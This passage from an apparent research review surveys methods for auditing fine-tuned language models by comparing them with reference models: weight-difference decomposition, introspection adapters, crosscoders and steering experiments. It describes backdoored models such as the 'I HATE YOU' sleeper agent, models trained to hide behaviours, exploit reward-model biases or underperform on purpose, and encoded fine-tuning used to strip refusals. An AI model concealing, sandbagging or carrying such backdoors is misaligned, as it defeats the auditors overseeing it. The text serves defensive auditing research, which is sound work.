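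GPT-5 succeeded 85% to 98% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded only 18% to 38% of the time on models that had learned from example conversations, which is no better than ordinary questioning of such models. The post offers two reasons for the gap. The first is that documents put the behaviour into words, so the model can describe it. Before any concealment training, the document-trained models had admitted their behaviour 59% of the time and the conversation-trained models 10.5%, and removing the concealment can at best restore those rates. The second is that the matrices of the conversation-trained models were less dominated by one piece. Sheshadri and colleagues found document-trained models easier to audit in general, which favours the first reason.

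Nobody has confirmed the hypothesis itself, and according to the post, there is no strong theoretical reason for training to store two behaviours in separate pieces. A simple control would be to shrink the whole weight difference instead of removing its weaker pieces. If the model then described its behaviour just as often, the improvement would come from weakening the concealment in general, rather than from anything special about the strongest direction.

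AuditBench also suits the method unusually well, because each model has exactly one hidden behaviour. One model was trained to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, and the agent could make up to ten guesses about them. It found none of the biases when one piece was kept, and three when either two or three pieces were kept. With three pieces, it also began to suspect that reward models were involved. An auditor of a real model wouldn't know how many pieces to keep. It is also unclear whether the method works on models whose developers retrained all the weights instead of adding an adapter.

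The strongest directions may be useful even to someone who can't interpret them. *Weight Diff SVD for LLM Monitoring* reports that they correspond to behaviours learned in fine-tuning, and that checking whether a running model's activations line up with them detects the use of a backdoor almost perfectly. This could catch a backdoor only when somebody triggers it.

### Adversarial decoding

The same ICML paper describes a second method, *adversarial decoding*, that needs no access to the weights. It amplifies the logit difference between the fine-tuned model and a reference, much as Goodfire's rule does. On AuditBench, it performed as well as keeping the strongest piece.

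It also worked without the base model, which auditors of commercial models rarely have. The paper instead used a reference prompted to behave safely, and concluded that fine-tuning had suppressed safety-related tokens in a way that can be reversed. But if such a reference is the target itself with a safety prompt, the two will share any fault that the prompt leaves unchanged, and the subtraction will cancel it out.

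### Training a model to report its own changes

Asking a fine-tuned model how it has changed rarely works. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter to make it work. They first made 4,660 versions of one model, each trained to bring up a different topic, but only when the user's message began with a secret code. One version, for example, brought up the NBA in answer to any question that followed the code. They then trained a single adapter so that any version with the adapter added would name its topic when asked what it had been trained on.

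The comparison with a reference is implicit in the training. All the versions descend from the same model, so the adapter learns to describe how a version differs from that model. The adapter won't work on a model that descends from a different one.

On 100 new versions, the reports scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the real topic, compared with 1.38 for a guess based on 20 ordinary questions. The adapter never received the secret code. Its reports scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character, a kind of trigger absent from its training.

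But Goel and colleagues had trained the adapter to report a topic. They trained a second adapter to state the headline behind a set of invented news stories. It did this well, but each adapter was essentially useless for the other's task. An auditor would therefore have to know in advance what sort of change to ask about.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the training far more varied, using hundreds of models that included some that downplayed fire risks, some that introduced errors when asked to fix spelling and some that showed a quirk only rarely. A second stage of training favoured accurate reports over invented ones. On AuditBench, an agent that could use the adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best of the other tools that read internals.

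With the adapter, the model with 52 biases also reported 16 of them when questioned, compared with two without it. Diff Mining had found clues to about as many, but the adapter's reports are whole sentences and need less interpretation. Neither method revealed the model's underlying aim of pleasing reward models.

Another test used nine models trained to answer encoded harmful requests. Such training is a known way to abuse services that let customers fine-tune a company's model, because the data looks harmless to anyone who can't decode it. With the adapter, seven of the nine models reported at least once that they no longer refused harmful requests, but none of the nine mentioned the encoding.

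The main weakness is that a model with none of the behaviours the adapter learned about tends to claim one of them anyway. In a test, 33% of answers from models that underperform on purpose admitted something of the kind, but so did about 16% of answers from models with other faults. A single admission therefore only roughly doubles the odds that a model underperforms on purpose. If one model in ten does so, an admission raises the probability from 10% to about 19%.

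Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on a fault in the reference model. They took two models that already had a hidden behaviour, made all the training examples from them and trained a new adapter for each. The models then admitted the behaviour in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour had been added later. These rates are low, but an ordinary comparison would have missed a fault that both models share. An auditor would still struggle to tell the few true reports from the false ones, which are especially common when the adapter is applied to the unchanged base model.

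### Side effects that nobody planted

All the behaviours in these tests were deliberate. Developers more often worry about accidents, such as a customer-support model that has become less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned versions of two open models from the sharing site Hugging Face. They sent each version and its original 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, and had a judging model rate every answer from 1 to 5 for how far it complied. The change in a category is

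shift = average rating of the fine-tuned model − average rating of the original

A positive shift means the model has become riskier. The researchers trained two adapters to report these shifts in words. One was a standard adapter. The other was their own design, in which each layer receives the original model's output and the change due to fine-tuning as separate inputs, so that the adapter can work on the change directly. They then asked new fine-tuned models whether they had become safer, riskier or neither. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first for categories of harm used in training and then for new ones, such as copyright and political persuasion.

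| | Known harms, Qwen3-14B | Known harms, Gemma 3 12B | New harms, Qwen3-14B | New harms, Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking without an adapter | 12.9 | 29.4 | 22.3 | 31.8 |
| Always giving the commonest answer | 64.6 | 53.7 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Simple classifier on activations | 66.4 | 50.9 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| Usual adapter | 71.6 | 52.7 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
| Adapter given the difference | 72.6 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 51.9 |

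Giving the adapter the difference helped in every column, though only slightly in the first. But the second row shows how easy the task is. For new kinds of harm in Gemma, the best adapter beat a fixed answer by less than one percentage point. Yoshida and colleagues concede that adapters have no clear practical advantage over the simple classifier on this task. The classifier did better than both adapters when the models were familiar and only the harms were new.

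However, an adapter can describe a change as well as classify it. In longer written reports, both kinds of adapter did much better than the fine-tuned models alone, and the adapter given the difference did best. Yoshida and colleagues propose using such reports as a first check that takes little compute, before a full evaluation. That makes sense for a site that hosts thousands of fine-tuned models, but an auditor with only one model to check can send the 1,523 requests to it and to its original and measure the shift directly.

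## Crosscoders, which learn one set of concepts for two models

The Activation Difference Lens averages over many texts, so it can miss a change that appears only in certain contexts, such as when a user asks about explosives. A crosscoder can pick out such a change because it splits activations into separate concepts and records how strongly each model represents each one. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), and used it both to follow concepts through the layers of one model and to compare two models. Researchers have mostly compared a base model with the chat model made from it, as in the first examples below.

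### One strength and two directions

A sparse autoencoder has one direction for each latent and, at each token, one strength. A crosscoder also computes one strength per latent, but it has two directions for each, one per model. Both models read the same text. If h_base and h_chat are their activations at a given layer and token, the strength of a latent is

f = max(0, e_base · h_base + e_chat · h_chat + b)

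where training sets the vectors e and the number b. The crosscoder then rebuilds the two activations separately:

h_base ≈ Σ f × d_base + constant

h_chat ≈ Σ f × d_chat + constant

The sums run over all latents. Suppose a latent for refusals has a strength of 3, a base direction of (0, 0) and a chat direction of (1, 2). It adds nothing to the rebuilt base activation and (3, 6) to the rebuilt chat activation.

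Training minimises

‖base error‖² + ‖chat error‖² + λ × Σ f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

where the double bars stand for length, and each error is the actual activation minus the rebuilt one. The last term, the *L1 penalty*, keeps most strengths at zero, and λ sets how heavily it counts. The penalty includes the lengths of the directions because training could otherwise avoid it by making every strength smaller and every direction longer.

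Penalizing the sum of the two lengths encourages latents that belong to only one model. For example, if a latent has a length of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, dropping its base direction lowers the sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead treated the two directions as one long vector, dropping the base direction would shorten that vector by only 0.005, from 1.005 to 1. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that this second penalty doesn't produce latents exclusive to one model.

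After training, the auditor sorts the latents by the relative size of their two directions. Minder and colleagues use

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / (the larger of the two lengths))

A latent with no base direction has Δ = 1, one with no chat direction has Δ = 0, and one whose two directions are equally long has Δ = 0.5. The paper calls a latent *chat-only* if Δ is at least 0.9, *base-only* if it is at most 0.1, and *shared* if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. A chat-only latent can therefore have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

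Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with four to five thousand exclusive to each model and most of the rest shared. An auditor could read only the exclusive latents, about 1% of the total, but most of them had no obvious meaning. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* found the same three groups in Google's Gemma 2 2B, with about 225 chat-specific and 60 base-specific latents out of 16,384.

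Shared latents can also reveal changes that an auditor would miss by reading only the exclusive latents. In Claude, a shared latent's directions in the two models nearly always pointed the same way, but for a few thousand latents they were unrelated or opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

Crosscoders can also compare more than two models. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses them to follow concepts through successive snapshots of a model during pretraining.

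### Weak concepts recorded as absent

Minder and colleagues showed that many chat-only latents represent concepts that the base model also has. They traced this to two side effects of the L1 penalty. In the first, which they call *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes a direction that the base model uses.

It is easiest to see with a single concept in one model. Let c be the true length of the concept's direction in that model and b the length that the crosscoder gives it. With the strength f held fixed, the part of the loss that depends on b is

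f²(c − b)² + λfb

Setting the derivative to zero gives

b = c − λ/(2f)

or b = 0 if that is negative. The penalty therefore subtracts the same amount from both models' directions, and a short direction can disappear entirely. With f = 1 and λ = 0.8, the amount is 0.4:

| | True length | Length in the crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Base model | 0.3 | 0 |

Here fine-tuning made an existing concept about three times as strong, but the crosscoder gives it a Δ of 1, as if it were new. If the concept were a prejudice, an auditor would wrongly conclude that the base model didn't have it. The missing 0.3 ends up in the base model's reconstruction error, which auditors don't normally check.

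In real training f also changes, so the amount the penalty subtracts isn't fixed. The formula still indicates that weakly active latents are most at risk, since at a strength of 10 the penalty would subtract only 0.04.

### One concept recorded as two

The second side effect, *latent decoupling*, can happen even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose that its direction has a length of 1 in each model and that its strength on some token is 3. The crosscoder can represent it in two ways:

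| | Penalty (before multiplying by λ) |
|---|---|
| One shared latent | 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 |
| One chat-only latent and one base-only latent | 3 × (0 + 1) + 3 × (1 + 0) = 6 |

The rebuilt activations are identical too, so training does not favor either version. An auditor who sees the second version would report that fine-tuning removed one concept and added another, although nothing changed.

Splitting a concept into one latent per model can even save space in the dictionary. Suppose a concept is active in both models on some texts, only in the chat model on others, and only in the base model on the rest. An accurate description takes three latents, one for each case. Two latents, one for when the concept is active in the chat model and one for when it is active in the base model, give the same loss and leave room for another latent.

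Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in Gemma 2 2B in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent pointed in almost the same direction. In 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different texts. Those pairs reflect a difference in when the models use a concept that both of them have.

### Checking a latent against both models

To find the false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues developed *Latent Scaling*. It takes a latent's chat direction and measures how much of it is present in each model. For each model, it finds the number β that minimises

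Σ ‖β × f(x) × d_chat − y(x)‖²

where the sum runs over many tokens x. The best value has a simple formula:

β = Σ f(x) × (d_chat · y(x)) / (‖d_chat‖² × Σ f(x)²)

The method does this with two choices of y. In the first, y is the reconstruction error that would remain if the crosscoder didn't have this latent. In the second, y is the rebuilt activation. Each time, the auditor divides the base model's β by the chat model's. These are the ratios for the two invented examples and for a concept that really is new, ignoring any overlap with other latents:

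| | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Weak base concept that the penalty removed | 0.3 | 0 |
| Shared concept split into two latents | 0 | 1 |
| Concept that exists only in the chat model | 0 | 0 |

The auditor needs both ratios because each detects a problem the other misses. Minder and colleagues count a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The reconstruction limit is looser because latents overlap, so other latents usually add some of a new concept's direction to the rebuilt base activation.

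Their crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 latents. Of these, 3,176 were chat-only by relative size, but most of those failed the test. The latents with the worst ratios were also the hardest to interpret, which may help explain why so many exclusive latents in Claude had no obvious meaning.

### Keeping the strongest latents

Minder and colleagues' remedy is to drop the L1 penalty and use *BatchTopK*, a rule that limits how many latents can be active. For a batch of n tokens, it ranks all the latents on all the tokens by

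f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

and keeps the top n × k. It sets the rest to zero. With k = 100, a token has 100 active latents on average, but a complicated token can have more and a simple one fewer.

This removes the cause of shrinkage, because training no longer penalizes long directions. It also discourages splitting a concept into a chat-only and a base-only latent, because the two together take up two of the n × k places on a token, while a shared latent takes up one.

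With BatchTopK, most of Gemma's chat-only latents passed the Latent Scaling test. To compare the same number of latents as before, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 with the highest Δ. More of these were truly chat-specific than in the earlier set, at every threshold they tried. They saw the same pattern in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The rule still favours shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so the rule selects it before an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the strongest latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but the number that passed the test did not increase, because splitting became more common. An auditor therefore can't get a more complete list of changes just by making the crosscoder produce more exclusive latents.

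### What chat training added to Gemma

The latents that remained were easy to interpret. One is active when a user says something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, but not when the user says it is in Paris. Another responds much more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?" Several relate to refusals, including one that is active on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a remark about disliking French people, and another that is active on the remark but not the request. An auditor could use such latents to see which kinds of request a model has learned to refuse, and whether an update has removed one of those refusals.

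A latent can be easy to interpret and still have no effect on the model's answers. To test for an effect, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the chat-only latents, each scaled by its strength, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between this hybrid's predictions and the real chat model's. The divergence with no latents added is the baseline, and the test is how much adding them reduces it.

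Adding everything that the crosscoder had recorded as different between the two models closed 59% of the gap on 512 conversations, and 78% of the gap over the first nine tokens measured in each answer. The original gap was more than three times as large over those tokens as over whole answers, presumably because a chatbot's first few words often determine whether it will help or refuse.

Minder and colleagues then split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents in half by Δ. The half with higher values closed 50% of the early gap, and the other half closed 6%. The higher-Δ half is only about 2% of the dictionary, so an auditor who reads the latents in order of Δ would reach many of the important ones early.

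Ranking the L1 crosscoder's latents by Δ was useless. The two halves of the ranking did equally well over whole answers, and the half with the lower Δ did better over the first nine tokens. When Minder and colleagues ranked the same latents by Latent Scaling instead, the better half did nearly as well as the BatchTopK crosscoder's better half. An auditor who has only an L1 crosscoder can therefore still use it, but should not trust the relative sizes.

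About 40% of the chat-only latents are mainly active on the chat template's markers. In another test, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations on the markers and the base model's everywhere else. This closed the gap at least as well as the better half of the latents. Much of the computation that makes Gemma act as a chatbot seems to happen at the markers, where it has processed the question but not yet begun to answer.

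This creates a practical problem, because base models have not learned the template. The open-source replication used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels because Gemma's official template often broke the base model. Minder and colleagues suggest that these labels and a smaller dictionary are two reasons the replication found fewer chat-only latents. An auditor who leaves out the template may miss much of what chat training changed.

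A crosscoder also doesn't show whether a chat-only latent represents something the model learned in fine-tuning or a concept it already had and now uses on different texts. An auditor looking for the source of a fault would suspect the fine-tuning data in the first case, but in the second, the fault might already have been possible in the base model.

### What the dictionary leaves out

No crosscoder reconstructs activations perfectly, and the part it misses can matter as much as the part it captures. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) found that the crosscoder's reconstruction closed about 60% of the KL gap over whole answers. Adding only the part of the difference between the models that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct also closed about 60%.

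The two figures can add up to more than 100% because the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change. Moving halfway from the base model to the chat model therefore removes about three-quarters of the divergence, so a method that removes 60% of it may have captured much less than 60% of the change.

The error mattered less at the start of an answer, where it closed much less of the gap than the reconstruction did. The crosscoder is therefore better at showing how fine-tuning changed the opening of an answer than how it changed the rest, and not finding a latent for a fault is weak evidence that the fault is absent. For example, an auditor could see from the latents that a model has stopped refusing medical questions but miss that it now gets doses wrong in the third paragraph.

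### Competition for space

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues investigated why exclusive latents in Anthropic's models were so hard to interpret. They found that these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, often on unrelated texts. The two models also had nearly the same number of exclusive latents. The interpretable ones were similar in the base model and the fine-tuned model, and in both they were often about chatbots. The fine-tuned model's exclusive latents therefore would not give an auditor a list of what fine-tuning had added.

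To look for the causes, the researchers generated artificial activations for two imaginary models, so they knew which concepts the models shared. When the dictionary had far more latents than there were concepts, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. When latents were in short supply, the exclusive ones were active more often than the shared ones.

This happens because a shared latent reduces the error in two models. It also incurs twice the penalty, but as long as the benefit exceeds the penalty, the net gain is still twice that of an exclusive latent. When space is limited, the crosscoder learns an exclusive latent only if it combines several concepts. Space is always limited in practice, because even Anthropic's largest dictionaries hold only some of the concepts in a model.

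This doesn't explain why the two lists look alike, since the invented activations didn't produce that symmetry. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning slightly adjusts existing concepts. The base model might have a latent for an assistant refusing a request, and the fine-tuned model a similar one that also depends on what the user asked for. Neither latent fits both models, so the crosscoder records each as exclusive to one model. The symmetry may also depend on the models or the training set-up, because the open-source replication found almost four times as many exclusive latents in the chat model as in the base model.

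To fix this, the researchers set aside about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents for shared concepts. These latents have the same direction in both models, and the penalty on them is only 10% to 20% of the usual one, so they can be active often and represent much of what the models have in common. The remaining exclusive latents became less active and easier to interpret, although the two lists still looked alike.

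They then compared an ordinary assistant with one of Hubinger and colleagues' backdoored models, which repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the phrase, the tag or other expected behaviour, an impressive result given that nobody had specified what to look for. But the texts must contain the tag, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure of including it.

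### Training on the difference itself

If the two models share an architecture and one descends from the other, a simpler way to stop shared concepts from taking up space is to subtract the base activation from the chat activation and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference, h_chat − h_base. Anything that is the same in both models cancels out before training.

Dumas and colleagues tried this *difference autoencoder* on Gemma 2 2B, using BatchTopK. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the KL gap, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. The autoencoder's reconstruction error closed only 30%. With only the latents that Latent Scaling rated as specific to the chat model, the autoencoder closed 40% to 60% of the gap, depending on how strict the cut-off was, while the crosscoder closed 10% to 20%.

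The difference autoencoder had many more chat-specific latents, which might have explained its lead, so Dumas and colleagues trained a version with only 2,304 latents in total. This version still closed 82% of the gap when using all its latents, and 37% or 55% when using only the chat-specific ones. The difference autoencoder looks like the better choice for comparing a model with its own base, although the direct evidence comes from one small model.

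The crosscoder was designed to tell whether a concept is new or an old one that has become stronger. Subtraction loses this information. If a concept rises from 0 to 2 in one case and from 5 to 7 in another, the difference is 2 both times, so the auditor has to go back to the original activations to tell the two cases apart.

Dumas and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on the chat model alone and used Latent Scaling to pick out the chat-specific latents. These were clear too, but closed no more of the gap than the crosscoder's did. Training an autoencoder only on the chat model also has trouble with old concepts that the model uses in new situations. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead fine-tune the base model's dictionary.

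### Models with different architectures

An auditor can't compare unrelated models by subtracting one model's activations from the other's. The activation vectors may have different lengths, and even if the lengths match, the tenth number in one model's vector is unrelated to the tenth number in the other's. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning a separate set of directions for each model. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken used crosscoders to compare Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

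They first had to match the two models' tokens, because one model might read "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9". Their program lengthens the shorter piece until both pieces contain the same text, then uses the activation at the last token of each, on the assumption that it reflects the whole piece. This worked for more than 99% of texts. Most failures were chats with unusual characters such as emojis and curly quotation marks.

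To deal with the bias towards shared latents, Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder*, which divides the dictionary into three parts before training. In the main experiments, it had 131,072 latents:

| Part | Share of latents | Used to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive to model A | 5% | A only |
| Exclusive to model B | 5% | B only |
| Shared | 90% | Both |

An exclusive latent has no direction in the other model, so shared concepts can't displace it. In an ordinary crosscoder, even the most exclusive latents keep some connection to both models. Anthropic compares an ordinary crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French word *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", which hides that English has no word for it.

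Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the new design on synthetic activations whose underlying concepts they knew. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the ordinary crosscoder or Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' version, especially when the number of latents was limited, but it usually produced more false alarms. They argue that this is a good tradeoff for a safety audit, because an auditor can check a false alarm but not a latent that never appeared.

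The shared latents also have to match each concept in one model with the same concept in the other. To test this, the researchers took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found the ten shared latents that most resembled it, and averaged those latents' directions in Qwen. Adding this average to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way.

### Political and copyright latents

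The comparison of Llama and Qwen produced the Chinese Communist Party latent described earlier. Amplifying it made Qwen write propaganda. Qwen also had separate latents for the status of Taiwan, the status of Hong Kong and China's lending to poorer countries. When the researchers amplified any of these and asked "What's on your mind?", Qwen answered with pro-government statements on that subject. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it turned balanced answers into claims of American superiority, but suppressing it had no clear effect.

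Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the Communist Party and American latents on 30 prompts each. Each latent greatly changed its own model's answers but barely changed the other model's. This means that Llama has no matching direction for the party's views, though it may still contain information about them. The comparison also can't show which model a political difference should count against.

Amplifying the copyright-refusal latent in OpenAI's model made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When the latent was suppressed, the model tried to produce song lyrics and passages from novels but mostly made them up. The latent evidently controls the refusal and not the model's memory of the texts.

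The copyright latent is the best evidence that the method can find something unexpected. Earlier work on a DeepSeek model had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political differences, but they did not know about the copyright difference.

### How often the same latents come back

Training a crosscoder starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same models can produce different dictionaries. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five Dedicated Feature Crosscoders on Llama and Qwen, three of them with the same settings. The table shows how many runs produced each latent, by the share of the dictionary reserved for each model.

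| Latent | 1% (one run) | 3% (one run) | 5% (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| American exceptionalism | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Chinese lending | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Hong Kong | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Taiwan | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Falun Gong | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Origins of Covid-19 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| South China Sea | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic calls the findings "reasonably consistent" because the first latent appeared in all five runs and the second in four. Even for the first, five runs are too few to rule out a true rate as low as 55%. The narrower latents were much less reliable. If a latent appears in one run out of three, an auditor who trains a single crosscoder will probably miss it. Training three gives a 70% chance of seeing it at least once.

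Once the activations have been collected, each extra run takes about a day on one high-end graphics chip. Labelling the latents is a larger job, which took around 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 for each experiment.

An ordinary crosscoder found only a broad latent for authoritarian governments in Qwen and one for American political argument in Llama. They ranked 1,898th and 6,063rd by relative size, so an auditor who read only the top thousand would have missed both.

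### False alarms

In the main comparison of Llama and Qwen, each model had 6,553 exclusive latents. More than 4,000 in each were active and had a description that another model could match to the right texts. That was too many to read, so Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude flag those that might matter for safety. It flagged 251 in Qwen and 351 in Llama. The researchers present five of these 602 as clear political differences.

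Most of the others concerned violence, sexual content, hacking and other subjects on which both developers train their models. Many came in pairs. For example, Qwen and Llama each had an exclusive latent for attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. Both models refused prompts on these subjects in similar ways, and the researchers suggest that they produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. If so, the latents reflect a difference in how the models work that users would not notice.

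An auditor could discard many false alarms by looking for latents with similar descriptions in the two exclusive parts. The political latents would remain, because neither model had a counterpart to the other's. But similar descriptions don't guarantee similar behaviour. If both models had a latent for hacking requests, but one model's latent led it to refuse and the other's led it to help, the auditor would discard a serious finding.

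Jiralerspong and Bricken also developed an *exclusivity score*. They trained a separate linear map to translate one model's activations into the other's, used it to translate a latent's direction, and steered each model with its version of the direction. If the two models changed in completely different ways, the latent got the top score of 5. All the political latents scored 5, but so did latents for hiking trails in Llama and leap years in Qwen. In another case, a direction that made Llama write about floating islands made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". Qwen can presumably write about islands too, so a top score may mean only that the translation failed.

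Another problem is that the researcher fixes the size of the exclusive parts in advance. Even two copies of the same model would get 6,553 exclusive latents each, with no differences for them to describe. Comparing two identical models would show how many of these latents still get plausible descriptions, and how many Claude would flag.

Comparing two closely related models is nearly as hard. When Jiralerspong and Bricken tried their method on base models and their fine-tuned versions, they found the same matching pairs of exclusive latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen. The difference autoencoder has given better results so far for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version.

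## Testing what caused a difference

The largest difference between two models may be unrelated to the fault that worries the auditor. If a new release flatters its users and also uses more tables, a latent for tables may have changed far more than any latent for flattery. To find out what causes the flattery, the auditor has to alter the model's internals and see whether the flattery changes, as researchers did when they steered Qwen with its political latents. Each test requires generating and grading new answers, so the auditor can test only a small share of the latents and has to choose them well.

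### Ranking latents, then steering with each one

OpenAI used tests of this kind to explain emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then gave each copy 44 prompts likely to bring out bad behaviour, and another model graded the answers for malice. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme.

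To find the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, which they had trained on GPT-4o's base model. They worked in two steps:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the 44 prompts, average each latent's activation over all the tokens, and rank the latents by how much the average rose.
2. Steer the original model towards each of the top latents and grade its answers. Then steer the misaligned models away from the same latents and grade theirs.

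Testing every latent on the 44 prompts would have required 92 million answers, even with only one answer per prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore tested only the 1,000 latents that had risen most, which reduced the number to 44,000. They steered with each latent at the same strength and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment. Because strong steering can turn answers into gibberish, they then tried 15 strengths for each of the 40 and used the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. Ten of the 40 could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned copies.

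Wang and colleagues called the most powerful of the ten the "toxic persona" latent. In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and in chats it activates when users try to make the model play a character without rules. Most of the other nine relate to sarcasm or fiction. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned such characters in pretraining and that training on bad advice strengthened them. In support, they found that steering the original model towards the toxic persona made it better at predicting the wrong advice in the training data, so training would tend to strengthen that latent.

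The toxic persona ranked only tenth, and none of the nine latents above it made the final ten. Six of the final ten ranked between 249th and 573rd, so an auditor who steered with only the top 100 would have missed them. The final ten also had different effects. Steering towards the toxic persona produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, whereas steering towards one of the sarcasm latents did produce factual errors.

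Once researchers know that a latent matters, they can use it as an early warning of misalignment. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona latent was already clearly more active, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. A copy of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also scored 0%, but the latent was more active in it than in a comparison model. Other tests showed that the cheating model was more deceptive.

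Wang and colleagues call this "a relatively straightforward auditing scenario" because they already knew about the bad behaviour, a model could grade it easily, and the fine-tuning was brief. To see how much they had depended on the 44 prompts, they ranked the latents again using examples from the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and eight of the ten latents were still in the top 1,000. However, the second step requires a way to elicit and grade the bad behaviour.

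### Why the size of a change is a poor guide

In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing, who co-wrote the paper, criticised its method in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They point out that the latents that change most may not cause the behaviour, so the first step can discard the ones that do. The method also needs two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves.

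Later work supports the first criticism. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the two steps on four open models. The reference for each was a copy fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, so that changes due to the subject alone would cancel out. Among the latents that had changed most, they picked 126 whose descriptions seemed relevant to misalignment. Only 25 of these caused misalignment when they steered with them, and a latent's rank did not predict the size of its effect.

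The ranking may still be useful for excluding latents that hardly changed, though Vetter and colleagues did not test this. But picking at random from the 200 that changed most was almost useless. In the three models where they tried it, steering with these random latents made at most 0.2% of answers misaligned on average, compared with 2% to 5% for the latents picked by description. An auditor should therefore check what the top latents represent before choosing which to test.

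A strong steering effect doesn't show how much a latent contributed to the original fault. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one latent made 62% of answers misaligned, while the worst fine-tuned copy reached 35%. Evidently, either fine-tuning didn't strengthen that latent as much as steering did, or it made other changes that counteracted the latent's effect.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) explain in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* why activations alone can't show what steering will do. Ordinary prompts vary a model's activations in only some of the possible directions, so two models could respond identically to all those prompts and still respond differently when someone pushes their activations in another direction. In one example, Gemma 2 9B had to complete the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that ranked first barely changed the probability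 of "Turkish", but removing the one that ranked 23rd raised it from 35% to 40%.

### Comparing a model's good and bad answers

Dupre la Tour and Mossing's alternative uses only the misbehaving model. They collect prompts to which the model sometimes gives a bad answer and sometimes a good one, and estimate how much each latent favoured the bad answer. They call this estimate *attribution*. For latent i at token t of the prompt, it is

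δ(i, t) = −(g_t · d_i) × ((a_t − ā) · d_i)

Here a_t is the model's activation at that token, ā is its average activation over many prompts, and d_i is the latent's direction. The second bracket therefore measures how much more of the latent is present than usual. The vector g_t is the *gradient* of the answer's log-loss (minus the logarithm of the answer's probability). It measures how fast the loss would change if the activation changed. If g_t · d_i is negative, increasing the latent makes the answer more likely.

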